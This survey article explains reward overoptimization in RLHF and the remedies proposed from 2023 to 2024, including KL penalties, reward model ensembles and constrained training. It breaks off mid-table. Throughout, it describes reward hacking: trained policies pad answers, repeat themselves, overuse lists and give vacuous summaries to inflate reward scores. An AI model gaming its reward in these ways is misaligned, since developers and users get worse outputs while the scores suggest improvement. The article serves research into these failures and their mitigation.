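# Reward model ensembles and other remedies for reward overoptimization, 2023 to 2024

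## What reward overoptimization is and how it is measured

Reward overoptimization is a training failure in which a language model's scores from a reward model keep rising while its responses get worse. The reward model is a second neural network that predicts, as a single number, how much people would like a response, and developers often train language models to score well with it. At first the responses improve along with the scores, but they get worse if training goes on too long. Many papers call this failure reward hacking.

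Reward overoptimization arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw text predictors into usable assistants. The reward model in RLHF imitates human judgement imperfectly. Since October 2023, researchers have proposed several remedies, such as scoring each response with a group of reward models (an ensemble) or limiting how far training may push a reward. Judging these remedies requires knowing where the reward comes from and how to tell when it has gone wrong.

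### From comparisons to a score

Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers that people wrote. Such answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or safety there is often no single correct one to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In one of its examples, two models are given a prompt about who the South African president is. One answers Jacob Zuma, and the other answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The annotator picks the second answer. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one make one preference pair.

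Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected human preference data at OpenAI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time for some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yields many pairwise comparisons.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, turns two of these numbers into a probability that a person will pick the first response:

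P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_winner) − r(x, y_loser))

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and researchers have to choose one.

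InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labelers and tested them on others, the models correctly predicted about 70% of the other labelers' choices. That accuracy is respectable given how often labelers disagree, but it leaves many errors that optimization can exploit.

There are two common ways to use the finished reward model. The simpler is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. The other is reinforcement learning, in this period mostly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model is the policy, a rule for choosing responses. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, limiting the size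 of each update. These steps are then repeated. This can work so well that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### What it looks like

A common symptom of reward overoptimization is padded answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with reward models for three kinds of task. On general question answering, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. By comparing rewards among answers of similar length, they found that only 2% of the gain in reward on this task came from anything other than length. The share was 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions. Longer answers can be better, and simulated judges did favor the padded ones. But PPO with a reward for length alone, and no reward model, did nearly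 as well with those judges. On question answering, its answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO with the reward model.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of policies to summarize Reddit posts, each optimized harder against a reward model than the last, and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization people liked them less and less, until higher predicted preference went with lower actual preference. For a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the overoptimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and goes on to beg for help. Summaries of quite different posts used much the same odd wording, which the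 reward model evidently overrated.

Reward overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, by the same measure. An overoptimized policy does well even on new prompts by the reward model's measure, but that measure doesn't quite match what people wanted.

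### Measuring it with a gold reward model

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires measuring it repeatedly during training, and human judgements at that scale cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as the winner. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and held back a tenth for testing. They then optimized a policy using only a proxy's scores, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores during training.

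They also needed a scale for how much optimization had taken place, and used the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. To compute it, sample responses from the trained policy, take for each the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become, and average. Zero means that nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Gao and colleagues worked with the square root of this quantity, d = √KL, and found that two short formulas fit the gold score R:

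Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how much overoptimization reduces the gain. The starting model has a score of zero.

For best-of-n there is a convenient formula for the distance, which Stiennon and colleagues had already used: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 12,500 it gives about 8.4 nats. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2, round numbers for the sake of illustration, and the best-of-n curve looks like this:

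| Responses drawn (n) | KL in nats | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.90 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, a KL of 6.25. Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred draws. After about 1,400 draws, each additional one makes the chosen answer slightly worse on average, while its proxy score still rises.

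Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000. The formula still held, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data they already had.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later corrected the distance formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proving that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence, not its exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Its true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The approximation is good when the most probable response has a probability far below 1/n². At n = 12,500 that means far below one in 156 million, a condition that long free-form answers will often meet but yes-or-no answers cannot.

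### What moves the peak

Larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization. As Gao and colleagues increased the size of their proxy models, β fell smoothly for both methods, roughly logarithmically with parameter count. In the illustration above, halving β to 0.1 would double the best attainable gold score to 2.5 and move the peak to a KL of 25. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to reach that KL.

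More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data improved results substantially, but training on the same data four times did not. Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

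Reinforcement learning with PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so comparing the two methods at equal KL is misleading. Their results look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to optimization leading the policy to produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent random noise in the proxy score would not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus noise, and the gold score and noise were normally distributed with equal variance. Quality would then still rise with the proxy score, on average by half as much.

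A gold reward model can measure how far the proxy departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, in which case results from the synthetic setting might not hold for human judges.

### The KL penalty and its limits

Before October 2023 the standard remedy was to charge the policy for moving. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each response's reward:

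R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

π is the policy in training, π₀ the model it started from, and λ the price. (Most papers write β for λ; it has nothing to do with the β in the curves above.) With λ = 0.04, a response that the policy has made 22,000 times more likely, or 10 nats, loses 0.4 points. Averaged over the policy's responses, the deduction is λ times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues wanted it to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model had seen. Ouyang and colleagues added it to InstructGPT expressly against overoptimization. It remains usual: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives it as a typical part of RLHF.

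The penalty's weakness is that it limits how far the policy moves from the starting model without correcting the reward model's errors. It penalizes a harmless change of style as much as an exploit of a blind spot if the two are equally improbable under the starting model. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the training sooner. At a given distance, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on the training settings and that the penalty could work better in other setups.

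The padding experiments support the same conclusion. Singhal and colleagues raised λ from 0.04 to 0.12. On question answering, the average length fell from 230 tokens to 120, close to the starting model's 100, but most of the reward gain also disappeared, and length still accounted for about 85% of what remained. On conversation, the answers did not get shorter.

Another option was to collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses during training and fit a new reward model to them. If α and β stay the same in every round, the reinforcement learning formula implies that splitting a distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues calculated this gain under simplifying assumptions. Each round also requires new human labels.

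The KL penalty also faces a theoretical objection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model while being no more useful than that model. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces a response that gets a vastly inflated reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty does make the policy more useful.

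The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, so this worst case is probably not what Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect the other condition applies, in which a reward model's errors depend on response quality and the responses it overrates most tend to be bad.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that training the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, also leads to overoptimization, often before the first pass through the data is complete.

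## Two proposals of October 2023: conservative ensembles and constrained training

Because the KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, two groups proposed in October 2023 to change the reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, scored each response with five reward models and discounted high scores on which the models disagreed. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, estimated the score beyond which each reward stops being a useful guide and trained the policy not to exceed it.

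### Three ways to combine five scores

Gao and colleagues had shown that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization. But a larger reward model has to start from a larger pretrained language model, and pretraining takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning several copies of a small model takes fairly little. Coste and colleagues trained five copies on the same data with different random seeds, which changes the starting weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the examples. The copies therefore make somewhat different mistakes, and a response that exploits an error in one may not get a high score from the other four.

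They compared three rules for turning the scores R₁, …, R_k into one reward:

Mean: (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

Worst-case optimization: min(R₁, …, R_k)

Uncertainty-weighted optimization: mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. (It is unrelated to the λ of the KL penalty.) Here is how the rules treat two responses when λ = 0.5:

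| | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.998 |
| Response B | 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.22 |

The mean ranks B higher because of a single very high score, while both of the other rules rank A higher. Coste and colleagues therefore call those two rules conservative, but not the mean, which a policy can still raise by exploiting one faulty member. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, and it has no setting to tune. Its drawback is that one member that underrates a good answer can hold down its score.

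Coste and colleagues took these rules from earlier work in optimization and reinforcement learning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, later derived all three from one formula. Suppose the five scores are five equally likely guesses at the true reward, and an adversary may shift probability toward the low guesses, paying a price β for each nat of KL divergence this causes. The lowest value the adversary can reach, with the price included, is

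r = −β log[(e^(−R₁/β) + … + e^(−R_k/β)) / k]

If β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the probabilities, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If the guesses follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). Using the mean therefore assumes that disagreement doesn't matter, using the minimum assumes that the reward model could be wrong by any amount, and using the uncertainty-weighted rule assumes a roughly normal spread.

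Response B's scores are far from normally distributed. With β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the full formula gives B a score of 0.72. The uncertainty-weighted rule gives 0.22, which is lower than any of the five scores and would rank B below a response that all five members scored at 0.3. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' scores can justify a value this low.

They also suggest taking β from the KL penalty, so that λ no longer needs tuning. With the penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used for PPO, λ would be 50, a hundred times their value of 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not match, and suspect that a tuned λ may be compensating for variances that don't reflect real uncertainty. A variance estimated from only five scores also has a typical error of about 71%. Earlier evidence had suggested that disagreement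 can be a weak signal. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that using an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing at random.

### What the ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold reward model experiment with open models. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating RLHF. It labeled pairs of the policy's responses to 46,000 instructions. They ran the experiments with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels swapped, to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

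The best-of-n experiments used the 44-million-parameter proxies and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. All three ensemble rules ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Neither conservative rule showed any overoptimization, but the mean showed some under label noise.

The win rates are easier to interpret than these percentages because reward scores have no natural zero. Coste and colleagues counted how often each ensemble's final answer had a higher gold score than a single model's. In the noisy best-of-n runs, the mean won 57.8% of the time, the minimum 58.3% and the uncertainty-weighted rule 58.2%. At 12,500 responses, nearly all of the benefit therefore came from having five models rather than from being conservative.

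The choice of rule mattered more with PPO. With noisy labels and the smallest proxies, policies trained on the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with single-model policies, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the uncertainty-weighted rule. With the largest proxies, the figures were 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the uncertainty-weighted rule. The five single models differed by three or four points, so the gap between the two conservative rules means little. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which studied reward models with several scoring heads on the same instruction data, cites prior work in which uncertainty penalties did no better than the minimum.

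In PPO, the conservative rules prevented overoptimization only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough, and it barely reduced quality. A single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which kept the gold score considerably lower. In a longer run of 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, with noisy labels and the 0.01 penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their highest values.

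Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This fits their explanation that the mean lets a policy exploit whichever member overrates it. Loss on held-out data did not predict which single models were vulnerable to overoptimization, so it would have been hard to pick the best one beforehand. The policy did not overoptimize against the model with the highest loss, but it did against some with lower losses. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

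In sample answers, the uncertainty-weighted rule reduced padding but did not supply facts the small model lacked. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated with small variations that it is "a major hub for a variety of airlines" until it reached the length limit. The policy trained with the uncertainty-weighted rule gave a shorter answer without the repetition, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive to the south.

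### Later tests of ensembles

Coste and colleagues left open whether the gains would hold for larger models and other data, or when developers keep collecting new labels and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of labeling, reward training and PPO with a 410-million-parameter policy, and in each round combined all the reward models trained up to that point. The mean of these models gave no significant gain over using only the newest one. Training a single reward model on the pooled data from every round worked best. When they increased the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters, both the mean and the minimum improved substantially and came close to the pooled-data method. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method. Their ensembles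 differ slightly from the original ones in that the members had different training data as well as different random seeds.

In the larger test, most of the older remedies, including ensembles, did not prevent overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them with a new method, using a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of four proxies. Like Gao and colleagues, Dai and colleagues attribute overoptimization to responses unlike the reward model's training data. When every token in a response was plausible given that data, a proxy agreed with the gold model on about 76% of comparisons. When some tokens were implausible, agreement fell to 58%, not far above chance. PPO produced more and more responses with implausible tokens as training continued,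 and all members of an ensemble may overrate these responses together.

### Finding where a reward stops helping

Moskovitz and colleagues started from a different problem. Developers often build a reward by adding several scores, such as one for helpfulness and another for safety, with fixed weights. Each score may stop tracking quality at a different level. If training stops when the first score reaches its limit, the others are still too low, but if it continues, raising the first score further makes the model worse. Weights that suit a short training run may also be wrong for a long one.

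Moskovitz and colleagues define a reward's proxy point as the level at which a higher reward starts to mean lower true quality. They looked for proxy points in a small dialogue task. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, wrote the next line of a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday human dialogues. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the line matches the one in the transcript, allowing for synonyms. The other was an intent score from a classifier that sorts lines into types such as questions and statements. The score was 1 if the generated line was the same type as the real one, and 0 if not.

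Moskovitz and colleagues trained some policies on METEOR alone and others on intent alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases an independent evaluation score rose and then fell, and the reward values at which it turned were the two proxy points. But rewards are often correlated. Training a policy to match the intent of the real line also changes its wording, and therefore its METEOR score, so the turning point for one reward partly depends on the value of the other. To account for this, they fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both rewards. It peaked at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which did not match the two separate turning points.

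### Weights that change during training

Moskovitz and colleagues used constrained reinforcement learning to make a policy stop at these values. In this method, a policy maximizes one quantity while keeping others within set limits. They had the policy maximize the negative of the KL divergence. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the policy stays as close to its starting model as it can while still bringing each reward to its target.

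The standard way of solving such problems is to fold the limits into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L = v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

Here v₀ is the negative KL divergence, v₁ and v₂ are the policy's average intent and METEOR rewards, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the targets, set at the proxy points. The multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ weight the rewards. Training alternates between changing the policy to raise L and changing the multipliers to lower it.

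Suppose the policy's intent score is 0.42 and its target is 0.48. The first bracket is −0.06, so raising μ₁ lowers L. The multiplier therefore grows, giving intent more weight in the next policy update. If the score overshoots to 0.50, the bracket becomes positive and the multiplier shrinks. Nobody has to choose the weights in advance, because they follow from how far each reward is from its target.

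Moskovitz and colleagues tried several versions. In μ-PPO the targets are minimums (v ≥ θ) and the multipliers cannot go below zero. A reward that has passed its target loses its weight, but it can still keep rising if training on the other reward pushes it up. In ξ-PPO the targets are exact (v = θ) and the multipliers can turn negative, which penalizes the policy for overshooting. A third version, All-PPO, maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, as ordinary PPO does, but treats the proxy points as upper limits.

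Over five seeds, ξ-PPO and μ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Ordinary PPO did worse, even though Moskovitz and colleagues chose its weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. The small gap between the two best methods may arise because μ-PPO does not pull a score back once it passes its proxy point, and its intent score kept climbing.

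All-PPO kept both rewards under their ceilings but did worse than the other two. Its objective pushes each reward up while its constraints push the same reward down, and the multipliers swung back and forth. Some of this instability is inherent in the method. The mathematical guarantee holds only under idealized conditions, and it covers the average of the policies over training, not the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap with a modified form of the alternating updates. ξ-PPO held up better than ordinary PPO in runs three times the usual length. However, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in the conference version of the paper that one run became unstable after about twice the usual training time.

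The thresholds have to be fairly accurate. With targets 10% too low, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but leveled off at a lower score, and with targets 10% too high, it ended up worse because it pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Targets from the joint surface worked better than those measured one reward at a time, which confirms that the correlation matters.

### Searching for thresholds in a single run

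Using ten training runs to find two thresholds would take a lot of compute for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried to find the thresholds during a single run with Nelder-Mead, a search method that needs no gradients. With two rewards, the method keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the policy toward each pair, and the search ranks the pairs by evaluation score. It then replaces the worst pair, usually by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two, so the triangle gradually moves toward higher scores.

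One such run, twice the normal length, did well against the other methods with a fraction of their total training. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small here, so the first triangle may already have contained a decent pair of thresholds. One search they show settled on a local peak instead of the best one. In a further test with three rewards, the search beat PPO using a third of the total training steps. The third reward was BLEU, a measure of word overlap and one of the six metrics in the main experiment's evaluation score.

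That evaluation score is a weak point of the study. It averaged three measures of overlap with the real reply and three measures of variety in the text. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose it because it would show overoptimization, not because it modeled human preferences. In one sample conversation, a speaker has just said how much they wanted to get into New York University, and the real reply is an expression of sympathy. Ordinary PPO produced "What were you trying to hide", which matched on intent and had an evaluation score of 0.62. ξ-PPO produced "What did you do?", which missed on intent and got 0.65, though neither is a good reply. The experiment shows that constraints can hold rewards at chosen levels and that the levels matter, but it gives little evidence of whether people would prefer the results.

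### What each method has to know

The main objection to constrained training, which Moskovitz and colleagues concede, is that it needs some access to the true objective. Finding the proxy points requires a measure of quality that is independent of the reward. Access to the true objective can be limited, however. When they cut the evaluations from 20 per run to 5, or about 50 over ten runs, the fitted surface kept its basic shape and its peak stayed in the same region. They suggest that a developer could occasionally pause training to get evaluations from human raters or another AI model.

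Even a good threshold may not be enough. When Dai and colleagues ran a constrained version of PPO in their larger setup, it held the proxy reward near its threshold as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. Many policies can have the same proxy score, and a limit on that score does not exclude the worse ones.

Conservative ensembles need no measure of true quality while the policy trains. Coste and colleagues used gold scores to choose λ and the KL penalties for their main comparisons, though most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. An ensemble does need at least one member that does not make the same mistake as the others, and no one can tell from the scores alone whether it has one, because five models may all give a high score to a bad response. Constrained training does not depend on disagreement between models and can work with a single reward, but someone has to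 find out where that reward fails. In the original two-stage procedure, that meant first deliberately overoptimizing a policy and measuring its quality as it got worse.

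## Helping or Herding? A test of ensembles on human preference data

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested whether the members of an ensemble make different mistakes, using human comparisons instead of a gold reward model. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, and by a wider margin when their members came from separate pretraining runs. But every member gave high scores to some of the same recurring flaws, which no way of combining the scores could remove.

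Gleave and Irving had reached a similar result in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They trained ensembles of up to 42 reward models to judge summaries, all starting from the same pretrained language model. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 at best, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. This weak correlation is their main explanation for why choosing examples to label by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. They suspected that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are too similar, and suggested pretraining several.

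### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues used T5, a family of Google language models. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models, one from each pretraining run, while a fine-tune ensemble combines five from the same run, much as Coste and colleagues had done.

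The experiments cover three tasks. TL;DR uses the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Helpfulness uses comparisons of an assistant's replies in a conversation. In XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes news articles, and the reward is a classifier's estimate of whether the article supports the summary.

The 25 reward models performed almost identically on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Larger differences appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues used one model to pick the best of 64 summaries and the others to score its pick. The picking model scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 points, about a quarter less than the picking model's figure, when scored by models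 from other runs. Two models from different runs picked the same summary out of 64 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models from the same run.

Eisenstein and colleagues describe reward models as underspecified because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, and the random seeds help determine which one training produces. Accuracy on familiar data does not distinguish these functions, but reinforcement learning widens their differences by moving the policy toward responses that the comparisons did not cover. During RLHF on TL;DR, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs.

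### Putting scores on a common scale

Scores from separately trained reward models can be hard to combine because they have no natural zero. Each model can settle on its own zero point, and on a different one for each prompt. Suppose one ensemble member scores responses A and B at 6 and 5, a second at 1 and 0, and a third at −3 and −2. Two of the three score A higher, but the minimum favors B because the third member's scores are the lowest for both responses. The median has the same defect, since it comes from whichever member's scores happen to lie in the middle. The mean still ranks responses to one prompt correctly, because a constant added to one member's scores shifts both averages equally.

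Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the training loss:

0.01 × (r(x, y_winner) + r(x, y_loser))²

The term is smallest when the two scores are symmetric around zero, so it gives all members roughly the same midpoint. The XSum/NLI classifiers did not need it, because they were trained on labels for individual examples instead of comparisons.

### What separate pretraining gains

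Two other models served as judges, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data and was prompted to say which response was better. The table gives the TL;DR results for best-of-64, with the mean as the ensemble rule. Each figure is the share of prompts on which the larger T5 scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy.

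| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

An ensemble of five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each did about as well as a single model with 3 billion. That is a real gain, but it requires the extra pretraining that Coste and colleagues used ensembles to avoid. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained models so that others would not have to repeat the work.

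PaLM 2 also rated single models significantly below ensembles on both TL;DR and Helpfulness. It rated the pretrain ensemble significantly above the fine-tune ensemble on TL;DR, but the difference was not significant on Helpfulness. Neither kind of ensemble helped much on XSum/NLI.

With reinforcement learning, ensembles of separately pretrained reward models delayed overoptimization. For the 770-million-parameter models on TL;DR, lowering the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the larger T5's average score for the policy from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 with a fine-tune ensemble. With a pretrain ensemble, the score rose from 1.85 to 2.04. The smallest reward models failed in all three setups, though the score fell least with the pretrain ensemble. PaLM 2's ratings showed more overoptimization than the larger T5's, probably because a judge trained on the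 same comparisons as the reward models shares some of their errors.

### Why the results were less favorable than in October

Coste and colleagues had found that conservative ensembles with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization altogether. The labels explain part of the difference. If a gold reward model overrates long answers, the experiment can't detect the error when a proxy learns to overrate them too. Swapping a quarter of the labels at random adds noise, but no consistent bias for every ensemble member to learn.

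The two studies also trained their policies for different lengths of time. Coste and colleagues tracked scores over single PPO runs, most of them 3,000 steps long. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each strength of the KL penalty, roughly until it stopped changing. They point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its current KL divergence, so a shorter run can hide how much the reward model can be exploited.

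"Helping or Herding?" also found little advantage in conservative rules. With the largest pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, the mean won 90.0% of comparisons, the mean minus one standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. The conservative rules did slightly better on this task only with the smallest models. However, best-of-64 is a mild test because it moves the policy by at most 3.2 nats, compared with 8.4 in the best-of-n runs of Coste and colleagues. The rules did about equally well in those runs too.

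### Bad habits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the outputs of policies trained with pretrain ensembles of the 770-million-parameter models. In the Helpfulness preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training, about half of the policy's responses were lists. On TL;DR, the summaries and the longest passage copied word for word from the post both doubled in length. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more.

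On XSum/NLI, the policy's summaries instead became much shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary with very few claims is easy for the article to support, so this is an easy way to score well on factual accuracy. Ensembles gained so little on this task because all the classifiers reward this same simple strategy.

The ensemble did not prevent any of these changes, because policies trained on its individual members changed in the same ways. The experiment shows a policy moving far outside anything in the preference data while all the reward models give its outputs high scores. No human raters compared the results, so the experiment doesn't establish how much people would have minded the lists.

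Ensemble members tend to disagree usefully about close calls, where small differences between them change which summary scores higher. But ensembles can be far too confident about inputs unlike their training data. For example, five members might all learn to reward length from a slight preference for longer summaries, each adding between 0.8 and 1.2 points whenever the length doubles. This hardly matters on ordinary summaries, but a policy can keep doubling the length, and each doubling earns at least 0.8 points even if the ensemble uses its members' lowest score. The mean minus one standard deviation also rises, even though the members disagree about the size of the bonus.

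More varied models do not reliably solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on math word problems, using the average verdict of four language models, each from a different family, as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the reward kept rising. The same thing happened with a single evaluator.

### How much error averaging removes

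*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab, puts numbers on the problem. Suppose each of k members has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is then

σ² × [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k]

Averaging five members with a correlation ρ of 0.5 leaves 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, or 60%, of a single member's variance. As the number of members k grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second approaches ρ, so at this correlation no number of members can bring the variance below 50%.

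| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
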